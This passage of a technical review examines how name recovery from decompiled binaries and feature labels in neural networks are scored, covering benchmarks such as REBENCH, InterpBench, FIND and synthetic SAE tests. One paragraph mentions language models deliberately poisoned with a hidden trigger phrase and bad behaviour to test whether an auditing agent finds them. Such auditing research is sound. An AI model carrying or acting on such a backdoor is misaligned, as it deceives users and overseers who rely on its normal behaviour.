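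*REBENCH* gives two reasons against the simpler method of using the debug record directly and ignoring the decompiler. First, the decompiler already uses that record to lay out the stack, so reading it separately would be redundant and could miss how the decompiler regroups variables. Second, decompiled code often has a different number of variables from the source, and a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to match a count that isn't in its input. The second reason seems stronger. In the example, the debug record lists one variable, while the code given to the model has three.

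*REBENCH* then removes duplicate functions, which it identifies by comparing only their code, whereas Jiang and colleagues also removed functions that shared a source name. *REBENCH* also drops very short functions, for example those with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code. Many of these only pass a call on to an outside library, and others just return or increment a value. The filters cut the unoptimised 64-bit functions from 4.64 million to 2.87 million, so a score on the rest is weak evidence of performance on the short functions that make up much of a real program.

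Some earlier studies gave models code decompiled with debug information present. That avoids most of the matching problem but makes the test easier than real work. In the example, the model would see one record with three fields and only have to name them, whereas an analyst first has to discover that `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14` belong together.

Any answer key has some defects, however researchers build it. A variable that the decompiler invented has no correct name, and a declared type may be only one of several that compile to the same code. The key also contains the programmer's original names, even bad ones.

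### Transformers with a known program

For a network, the closest equivalent is to write the program first and then turn it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each token separately, as a layer of neurons does, and others collect information from other positions, as attention does.

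Their main example, `frac_prevs`, calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network represents each token as 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, `is_x` is 1 if the token is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and `frac_prevs` holds the result. A layer of neurons sets `is_x`, and the next attention layer averages it over the tokens so far to get `frac_prevs`. A person chose both names, as with the names in a binary's debug information, so a researcher could check a label for either number against the program.

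A compiler can also produce training data, as it did for variable names. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model on pairs of compiled weights and RASP programs, then tested it on recovering programs from new weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it generated did the same thing as the originals.

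However, compiled networks are much easier to read than ordinary ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses each token's numbers into a shorter list. `frac_prevs` still worked almost perfectly with 6 numbers per token instead of 14.

A compressed sorting program sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network marks each token's target position by switching on one dimension out of several, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The compressed network therefore no longer follows the program exactly, and the compiler's annotations are no longer a dependable source of correct answers.

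Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train the weights and keep the key. They assign each step of a known program to a part of a new transformer, such as an attention head, and then train the transformer with swaps. For `frac_prevs`, a swap might go like this:

1. Run the program on "xacx" and on "aaaa".
2. Repeat the first run, but take the values of `is_x` from the second, where they are all 0. The program's output is now 0 everywhere.
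3. Make the same swap in the transformer, using the part assigned to `is_x`, and train it until its output is also 0 everywhere.

The transformer can still do some of the computation in parts that have no assigned step, so Gupta and colleagues also swap the values of those parts and penalise any change in the output. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.

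The collection has 86 transformers, whose weight distributions are much closer to an ordinary network's than Tracr's are. Methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) also behave more as they do on ordinary networks. Earlier tests had found little difference between two of these methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the benchmark's models (p ≈ 0.0004).

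The answer key is still imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping their values, the output did change. They acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely accurate, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

For feature labels, a bigger problem is that each model in the benchmark performs only one task. These models have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them. They also consider the benchmark unsuitable for judging descriptions in words.

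### Functions and images with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests the descriptions themselves, using more than 2,000 functions that each have a known description. About half work on numbers and half on strings, and a smaller group imitates parts of a language model. A labelling system can't look inside a function, so it has to choose inputs, receive the outputs and then describe what the function does.

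To imitate a neuron that responds to plants, the researchers told the language model Vicuna to answer 1 if a word is associated with plants and botany and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. "Garden" should score high and "car" low. To imitate a polysemantic neuron, they told Vicuna to accept either of two subjects, such as winter sports or time. The answer key depends on how well Vicuna follows these instructions, so they checked it against words that people had chosen for each of the 140 subjects. The average output was 0.85 for words that belonged to the subject and 0.08 for words from other subjects.

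The best system, an agent that ran its own experiments, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions often captured what a function does in general but missed an exception. For example, one function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". The label "gives the capital of a country" leaves out that exception, just as "words starting with S" leaves out that the feature is inactive on "short".

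The scoring makes some of these mistakes hard to catch. For descriptions in words, a language model is given three input-output pairs and picks the one that fits the description. If the correct pair is Germany and Berlin, the broad label passes as easily as the exact one. The 48% figure dates from 2023, and Astra's and Opus 5.5's work on the Breakout network suggests that current agents would probably do much better.

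Image classifiers come closer to having a real answer key, because each output neuron stands for a class that people named in advance. Neuron 504 of ResNet18, for example, stands for "coffee mug". These labels resemble the imported function names that survive in a stripped binary.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses output neurons to check a scoring method. A text-to-image model generates pictures of what the label describes, and the main score is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random ordinary photograph does. In ResNet18, correct class names scored 0.98 on average and randomly chosen ones scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

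So researchers can use the score to identify a correct label when the neuron stands for one thing that can be drawn. Kopf and colleagues then applied it to neurons in earlier layers, where labels from existing methods scored lower. Nobody knows the correct labels for those neurons, which may respond to textures or to several unrelated objects, so a low score could mean that the label is wrong or that no short label fits.

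*LINE* (2026), a newer method for labelling neurons in vision models, relies on the same test. It also generates images of candidate concepts while searching for a label, so its labels are scored on evidence much like the evidence used to choose them.

### Synthetic data with planted features

None of these tests can show whether an SAE has found the right features to label. To test this, researchers make up activations instead of taking them from a network. They choose a list of directions, the planted features, and add a few of them together to make each data point. They then train an SAE on these sums and count how many of the original directions it recovers.

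Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right level of activity, which nobody knows for a real network. These are the results for four types of SAE:

| | Three of the types | The fourth (TopK) |
|---|---|---|
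| All features equally common | Almost none recovered | 99.9% recovered |
| Some features much rarer than others | 7% to 9% recovered | 43% recovered |

In the first row, one of the three types, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, yet the three types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data. In the second row, which is more like real text, all four types accounted for about 71% but recovered almost only the most common features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the true features.

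When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them from the same data, so the task was possible in that case even with 32 times as many features as dimensions. TopK keeps the same number of features for every data point, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit makes training less likely to settle on a wrong solution.

They also looked for the same weakness on real activations, where nobody can count the true features. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the usual measures. Their labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and they scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts through features, compared with 0.72.

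This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one SAE's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training the directions does matter, but the label scores hardly reflect how far the directions move.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for poor recovery. It derives the solution that SAE training leads to and finds that the more true features share a dimension, the more the SAE underestimates their activations, and that some features vanish. If that is right, SAEs best recover the features that were already easiest to read.

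*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features occur far more often than others. Many features form hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when the "dog" feature is, and related features tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the true number.

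The best SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88. This score measures how reliably each SAE feature is active when its closest planted feature is. Planted features with no counterpart in the SAE don't lower it, so it doesn't contradict the 7% to 9%. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the information was available in the activations.

The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its features one after another, gave the best reconstructions but was poor at finding the planted features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its recovery of the planted features got worse. It had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. On a real language model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

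### How far the answers carry over

A held-out binary usually closely resembles the programs that analysts want to read, since researchers can build it with the same compiler and settings. *REBENCH* covers only C and C++ and leaves out programs that come without debug information. Malware may also deal with other subjects and use other names. But a compiler discards names in the same way from open-source and commercial programs.

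For networks, what researchers know and what they want to test rarely coincide:

| Source of the answers | Ordinary training? | Many features sharing dimensions? | Correct answers in words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output neurons of image classifiers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracr | No | No | Yes |
| InterpBench | Only partly | No | Not suited to this |
| FIND | No, prompts and code imitate the parts | Only pairs of subjects | Yes |
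| Planted features | No network | Yes | No |

A feature in a language model needs a "yes" in all three columns. Planted features, in the last row, come closest to the conditions that make labelling hard, but they are random directions with no associated text. They can show that an SAE has found the wrong thing to label, but not whether an explainer would label the right thing correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that realistic planted features narrow the gap. Their main evidence is that SAEs behave on the synthetic data much as they do on language models. For example, the same type of SAE has the best features in both settings despite fairly poor reconstructions, and simple classifiers beat SAEs at detecting a known concept in both. A benchmark that missed something essential about real activations would be less likely to reproduce these patterns.

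This is good evidence that the data is useful for comparing types of SAE, but weaker evidence that SAEs would recover features at a similar rate in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose the number of features, the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy without knowing the true values. Every planted feature is also a single direction, while some features in real networks seem to be circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails on data made to suit it will probably fail on a language model too, but one that passes may still fail there.

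InterpBench's networks are more like ordinary ones because they learn their weights. But their training prevents them from spreading a computation over parts that have no assigned step, which ordinary training allows. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting program without that restriction, the known program described the network less accurately as training had more freedom to change the network's solution. Anyone who makes a constructed network more realistic therefore has to check again that the known program still describes it.

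Because of this, researchers who study label scores often can't check whether a score is right. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) test only whether scores stay consistent when the set-up changes. They describe this consistency as a precondition for any claim that the scores measure what they should.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in an actual language model. Goworek and colleagues knew the trigger phrase and the bad behaviour in their poisoned models in advance, so they could tell that Astra had missed both. This kind of test can reveal that a method misses something important, and it uses a network that learned language in the ordinary way. But it provides one or two answers per model, and they concern the model's behaviour, so the correct label for any particular feature remains unknown.

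## Scoring a recovered name against the original

Researchers who have the programmer's original name still need a rule for how much credit to give a prediction that is close but not identical, and different rules can give very different scores.

### Four scores for one prediction

*REBENCH* gives an example in which the original name is `extract_trim_name` and a model predicts `get_file_name`. The possible scores include:

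| Rule | Words that count as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | – | 0 |
| F1 over identical words | "name" | 0.33 |
| F1 with synonyms | "name", and "get" for "extract" | 0.67 |
| F1 as *REBENCH* works it out | The same two | 0.8 |

Exact match requires the whole name to be the same, usually ignoring capitals and underscores. F1 combines precision and recall over the words in the name. Scoring that allows synonyms also accepts `num1` for `number1` and `calc_sum` for `compute_total`. The synonyms come from CodeWordNet, which Jin and colleagues used for SymLM to measure how close two programming words are in meaning.

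The last two rows differ only in how they treat "file". *REBENCH* counts two hits and one miss ("trim"), so recall is 2/3, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, "file" also counts as a wrong prediction, which lowers precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.67. Extra wrong words don't lower the score under the *REBENCH* rule, so `get_remote_encrypted_file_name` would also score 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the other definition.

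The 0.8 is probably a mistake in the example. In *REBENCH*'s next example, two acceptable variable names out of four score 0.5, which is correct only if the two wrong names reduce precision. The benchmark's results also include precisions as low as 0.02. But a reader who sees only "F1" can't tell which rule a paper used or whether synonyms counted. For example, the average of 0.277 that Jiang and colleagues report for SymGen already includes credit for synonyms.

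Even the stricter version of F1 fails to penalise some errors. Researchers usually treat a name as a set of words, as *BLens* (2024), a system for naming functions, does, so `int_to_string` would count as a perfect prediction for `string_to_int`. F1 also can't fall below zero, so a misleading name scores no worse than a placeholder left in place. Training or choosing models by F1 therefore doesn't favour ones that avoid wrong names the way FLIRT does.

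### How often two programmers agree

Exact match treats the programmer's name as the only right answer. To see how many other names people might have chosen, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, described programming scenarios to 234 students and professional developers. They asked for names for the variables, constants, data structures and functions involved, then estimated the chance that two developers would choose the same one:

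P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Each p is the share of people who gave a particular name. In one case, 28 of 35 people gave the same name to a data structure that describes a maze, and the other seven each gave a different one. The chance of agreement was therefore (28/35)² + 7 × (1/35)², or about 65%. This was the highest of 47 cases, and the median was the 6.9% mentioned earlier.

Actual agreement was even lower than the formula's figure, because the formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself. For a function that checks whether a customer has any benefits left, 41 people gave 40 different names. The formula gives about 2.6% agreement, but only one of the 820 pairs of people chose the same name, or about 0.12%.

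Exact match therefore understates how many predictions are good, but a tool can still score above 6.9%. DIRE matched 35% of variable names even in functions that weren't in its training data, probably because real code is full of conventional names like `i` and `len`. The scenarios mostly involved naming more specific things, such as the number of floors an elevator has to move.

Feitelson and colleagues found that people mostly understood names someone else had chosen. When asked what `arrangeFilesByName(files)` does, 98 of 100 people said it sorts a list of files. But for `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 thought it calculates a sum and 36 thought it transfers the money. So a predicted name doesn't have to match the original to be useful, and an analyst can still misunderstand one that matches exactly.

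*In Nomine Function* (2019), on another system for naming functions, compares some of its predictions with the source code. Counting only identical words, four of them would score as follows:

| Original name | Prediction | What the function does | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_files` | scan dir | Finds all the files in a directory | 0 |
| `get_trash_path` | new | Allocates memory for a string and changes the string | 0 |
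| `get_filename_ext` | get file extension | Gets a file's extension | 0.33 |
| `get_home_enviroment` | get home dir | Gets the path of the home directory | 0.67 |

"Scan dir" is a good name and "new" is nearly useless, yet they get the same score. In the last row the programmer misspelled "environment", so a model would have to reproduce the mistake to get a perfect score. The paper suggests giving each function several acceptable names, or asking experienced programmers to compare predictions with the source code.

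### Measuring similarity in meaning

A synonym list can match only the pairs it contains. An alternative is to embed both names and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. With the model Koller and Schmidt used, random pairs of names had an average similarity of 0.53, and 5% of them scored above 0.65, so they set the threshold there. Among predictions that shared no word with the original, 19.3% scored above it. Subtracting the 5% expected by chance gives their estimate, mentioned earlier, of about one in seven.

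Embedding similarity can't reliably judge a single name. Given one matched pair of names and one mismatched pair, the embedding model would rate the matched pair higher about 78% of the time, and a model trained on code would do so only 64% of the time. The method is more useful for comparing systems. Koller and Schmidt got much the same ranking of their seven language models whether they scored names by embeddings or by shared words.

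Neither method uses the surrounding code. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) instead gives a language model the decompiled code with its original variable names and asks it to judge the predicted names. This should help with cases like `buffer` and `packet`, where the better name depends on what the program does with the data.

### What *REBENCH* found

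*REBENCH* tested seven openly available models, including Qwen3 and Phi-4, after training them on 160,000 functions. They have 13 to 15 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025. None is a frontier model, so the results say little about what the best models of late 2026 can do. The table gives the best F1 that any of the seven achieved on 64-bit PC programs, with credit for synonyms in names but not in types:

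| Task | No optimisation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, from decompiled code | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Function names, from assembly | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Variable names, from decompiled code | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Types, from decompiled code | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Scores also depended on the processor. The best score for function names recovered from decompiled code was 0.38 on 32-bit PC programs but only 0.07 on programs for MIPS, a processor type common in routers.

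Some of *REBENCH*'s set-up was harder than real reverse engineering. Its worked example replaces even the names `printf` and `scanf` with placeholders, although these names normally survive stripping. The models also often ignored the required output format or left out some of the names, which lowered their recall.

The scores also depended on the decompiler. The models were trained on Ghidra's output, and their best score for variable names on 500 functions from real device firmware was 0.20 with Ghidra and 0.04 with IDA.

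Optimisation more than halves the number of variables in the benchmark, so the variable-name scores of 0.21 and 0.06 describe different sets of variables. The steep drop suggests that optimisation makes variables much harder to name, and *REBENCH* attributes it to the clues that optimisation removes from the code, but some of the drop may come from the change in the set of variables.

In two other studies, most of the apparent effect of optimisation came from a change in the functions tested. In Koller and Schmidt's test, the number of functions they could score fell from 220 without optimisation to 132 at the highest level. Average scores seemed to fall too, but when they compared the same functions at both levels, the change was between −0.006 and +0.033, depending on the model. *Enhancing Function Name Prediction using Votes-Based Name Tokenization and Multi-Task Learning* (2024) presents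 Epitome, a system that seemed to do better on optimised ARM programs. However, F1 was 76.4% without optimisation and 76.6% at level 3 when the test included only functions present at both levels.

### From 0.715 to 0.05

A system can also score far below its published result when someone else tests it. *REBENCH* cites AsmDepictor, which predicts function names from assembly and scored an F1 of 0.715 in its own paper. When Jiang and colleagues retrained it on their data, it scored 0.050 on unoptimised 64-bit PC programs and 0.047 on average across processors and optimisation levels. (*REBENCH* also mentions a score of 0.351, but that is SymGen's score on the same unoptimised programs.) Another system, XFL, fell from 0.68 to about 0.17.

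Jiang and colleagues attribute these drops largely to the duplicate functions described earlier. Their scoring accepts synonyms, so strict word matching can't explain the drops. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers removed duplicates. Abusabha and Hwang reviewed 66 studies of decompilation and say that the lack of reliable ground truth and standard benchmarks makes methods hard to compare.

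### Do predicted names help analysts?

All these scores rest on the assumption that a name closer to the original is more useful. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students. Each person answered two questions about each of four short functions. For each function, they were randomly assigned either plain Hex-Rays output or the same code with names and types predicted by DIRTY.

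The predictions made no significant difference to the number of correct answers. People given DIRTY's names took about 26 seconds longer per question on average, but this wasn't significant either. They still clearly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders.

These averages include one function for which DIRTY's suggestions misled many readers. The function walks through a tree and calls another function at each node. Its three parameters are the tree, the function to call and some extra data. DIRTY suggested sensible names and types but swapped the last two, so it named the extra data `cmp` and gave it the type of a comparison function. Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the parameters to their purposes correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Most of those who answered correctly had checked how the code used each parameter. One of them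 wrote that the line with the call was "at odds with the type information in the arguments".

An F1 score that pooled all the words in a function's variable names would not change if the names were swapped. Across the whole study, people who answered incorrectly also tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

Yang and colleagues then compared several similarity scores with people's performance. Jaccard similarity, which measures how many short character sequences two names share, had a correlation of −0.22 with correct answers and +0.52 with time taken. People tended to do worse and take longer where DIRTY's names were closer to the originals by this measure. BERTScore, which uses embeddings, had a correlation of +0.23 with correct answers. Three other scores were not significantly correlated with correct answers.

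The study had only four functions, and each measure gave one score per function, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate names are harmful. The same correlation would appear if DIRTY happened to name the hardest function best. The three other scores had identical correlations, as would happen if they put the four functions in the same order. The study therefore gives no good evidence that similarity scores track usefulness, but it's too small to show that they don't. DIRTY is also several years old, and better names might have helped more.

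In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a later experiment by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each solved two reverse-engineering puzzles, one with a language model's help and one without. With help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts, who gained little. People with help also recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types, but most of those that came from the model were unhelpful.

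The model could also summarise functions, identify known algorithms and look for vulnerabilities, so the predicted names may account for only a small part of the novices' gain. The same researchers surveyed 153 practitioners and found that 64% used language models to summarise functions, 28% to rename variables and 23% to rename functions.

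## Scoring a feature label by what it predicts

A feature has no original name to compare its label with, so researchers test whether the label leads to correct predictions. A second language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature is active, and the researchers compare these predictions with the activations recorded from the network.

### Three tests

Bills and colleagues introduced the first test, simulation, along with their labels for GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and a text and predicts the activation on every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p over all tokens in the test texts:

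r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

Most of the variation in an SAE feature's activation is between off and on, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that have yes-or-no answers and take less compute. In detection, the scorer uses the label to predict which unmarked texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, every text has some marked tokens, and the scorer predicts whether the label fits them. The marked tokens are the activating ones if the text activates the feature, and other tokens if it doesn't.

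A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active texts answered "yes" + share of inactive texts answered "no")

Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does always answering "yes". Some papers instead use the AUC, which is the chance that the scorer rates a random text that activates the feature above a random text that doesn't. Random guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring labels for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. In their tests, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while random labels scored 0.51 on both. They asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores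 and 0.59 with detection scores.

The tests can give the same label very different scores. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", for one Gemma feature, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from marked ordinary words, while simulation required it to work out which parts of a link activate the feature. Another feature is active on verbs such as "is" in explanatory sentences. Its label fitted the marked verbs well enough to score 0.9 on fuzzing, but it was too vague to pick out the right sentences and scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

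### A simulation by hand

Take the "stop" feature again, which is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and suppose that a scorer has the broad label "the word 'stop'". Here is an invented text of ten tokens:

| | Don't | stop | now | . | The | bus | stop | is | closed | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

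The averages are 1 and 2. For the top of the formula, the first "stop" contributes (10 − 1) × (10 − 2) = 72, the second contributes (0 − 1) × (10 − 2) = −8, and the other eight tokens contribute (0 − 1) × (0 − 2) = 2 each. The total is 80. The squared differences add up to 90 for the true activations and 160 for the predictions, so

r = 80 / √(90 × 160) = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67

The label scores 0.67 even though one of its two predictions of activity is wrong. It would score 1 if the text didn't mention a bus stop. Test texts usually lack such a mention, because researchers often simulate on a "top-and-random" set, which mixes the texts that activate a feature most with texts chosen at random, and few random texts contain "stop".

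On a whole corpus, the result depends on the choice of score. In the earlier example, "stop" occurred 1,000 times, and the feature was active on 60 of them, 40 after "don't" and 20 after "won't". Suppose that the corpus has a million tokens, that the feature is simply on or off, and that the scorer applies each label exactly:

| Score | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.83 |
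| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The broad label does better on balanced accuracy, and the narrow one does better on the other two scores. The broad label's 940 false alarms hardly affect its balanced accuracy because they are a tiny share of the 999,940 inactive tokens.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this problem into two checks on the scores themselves. They took neurons with a known best label and a list of the inputs it applies to. In one check they deleted half of the list at random, as if the label were too narrow. In the other they doubled the list with random inputs, as if it were too broad. Any usable score should fall both times. The table gives the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001:

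| Score | Half the list deleted | List doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation on a top-and-random set | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The simulation formula is therefore sound, but the usual choice of texts makes the scores unreliable. The failures occur mainly because features are rarely active. In calculations for ideal neurons, balanced accuracy and AUC passed the second check when the neuron was active on more than a tenth of the inputs. SAE features are usually active on a far smaller share.

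Balanced accuracy is still useful for spotting labels that are plainly wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 out of 1, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on a top-and-random set 0.66.

Harder inactive texts would help expose labels that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, and they suggest using texts that activate similar features. For the "stop" feature, these might include some about bus stops. Generating new examples from the label, as CoSy does with images, can miss labels that are too narrow. Every example generated from "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature, but none would contain "won't stop", so the test wouldn't show that the label leaves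 it out.

### A rule that never reads the label

The way a test is built can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The scorers, almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, ignoring both the label and the words, reached 0.979.

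Neuronpedia's active texts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91% of cases. The marks in these texts therefore nearly always include the centre. In the inactive texts, the software places the marks at random, but it resets its random-number generator to the same starting point each time. The marks then land in the same positions in text after text, and almost never on the centre. Here is an invented example, with an X for each marked token:

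```
active      . . . . . . . . X . . . . . . . .
active      . . . . . . . X X . . . . . . . .
inactive    . X . . X . . . . . . X . . X . .
inactive    . X . . X . . . . . . X . . X . .
```

The number of marks is also a clue. Inactive texts averaged 3.6 marks and active texts 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The marks in active texts and the number of marks in inactive texts follow from the stored activations, but the positions in inactive texts depend on the inferred starting point. If those positions were really random, the centre rule would score 0.880 on average and beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could be chance. The counting rule's result is firmer because it doesn't depend on the positions.

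The scorers did not necessarily use the shortcuts in the data. For 50 features, Chen looked at the texts where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Eleven were active texts without a centre mark, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. They also correctly rejected all five inactive texts that had one. So they seldom followed the centre mark, though 16 texts is a small sample. The evidence about counting is less clear, because the scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better. The 0.838 may well reflect real use of the labels, but the score alone can't show this, because a rule that doesn't use them scores higher.

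A model trained on such texts can learn to predict activations without the label. Chen trained a small network to predict activations on Neuronpedia's texts, and a version that never received a label reached 83% of the full version's score.

The repair has two parts, and the first is to cut texts at random positions. Chen ran simulation for 49 features on 64-token passages of ordinary web text cut this way. Always predicting activity at the centre now scored 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones, so both models' scores, though modest, depend on the label.

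In fuzzing, if the software copied each inactive text's pattern of marks from a randomly chosen active text, the marks would carry no information, and any rule based on them alone would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this result but didn't build such a test.

Jev had scored higher on the centred texts (0.478, compared with 0.331), but it ranked the features similarly on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.73). Chen therefore doesn't claim that the shortcut changed which features looked best. The sets also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive texts, which may have contributed to the drop in score.

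Simulation on top-and-random sets has a shortcut of its own. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI published, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Predicting each text's true average activation on all of its tokens would score 0.288. So a scorer can do fairly well by working out which texts are active, without finding the active tokens. Chen separates the two skills:

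r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Jev scored 0.331 on the randomly cut passages, and the first term contributed 0.285 of that, so most of the score came from finding the right tokens.

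### Scores that change with the sample

A reliable score should also stay much the same when researchers repeat the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this on two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives Pythia first, then Apertus:

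| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Sample of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection is the steadiest test overall, but its scores still depend heavily on the corpus and the sample. Fuzzing is unsteady throughout, even when only the label's wording changes. This fits poorly with the finding that fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings. The two studies used different scorers and calculated the score differently, so the conflict is unresolved.

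Together, these four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus, while the corpus alone accounted for 50%. So if two papers use different texts, a difference between their label scores is weak evidence that one SAE is better than the other.

Most of this variation disappears in averages: on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But for both simulation and detection scores, the ten best features in one sample of texts overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who selects the best-labelled features for further study may therefore be choosing largely at random.

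Some of the variation comes from differences in the text or the labels rather than noise in the tests. A feature for legal language may have little to respond to in a collection of computer code. The explainer also wrote new labels when the corpus or sample changed, so some scores may have changed because the label got better or worse. But simulation scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text.

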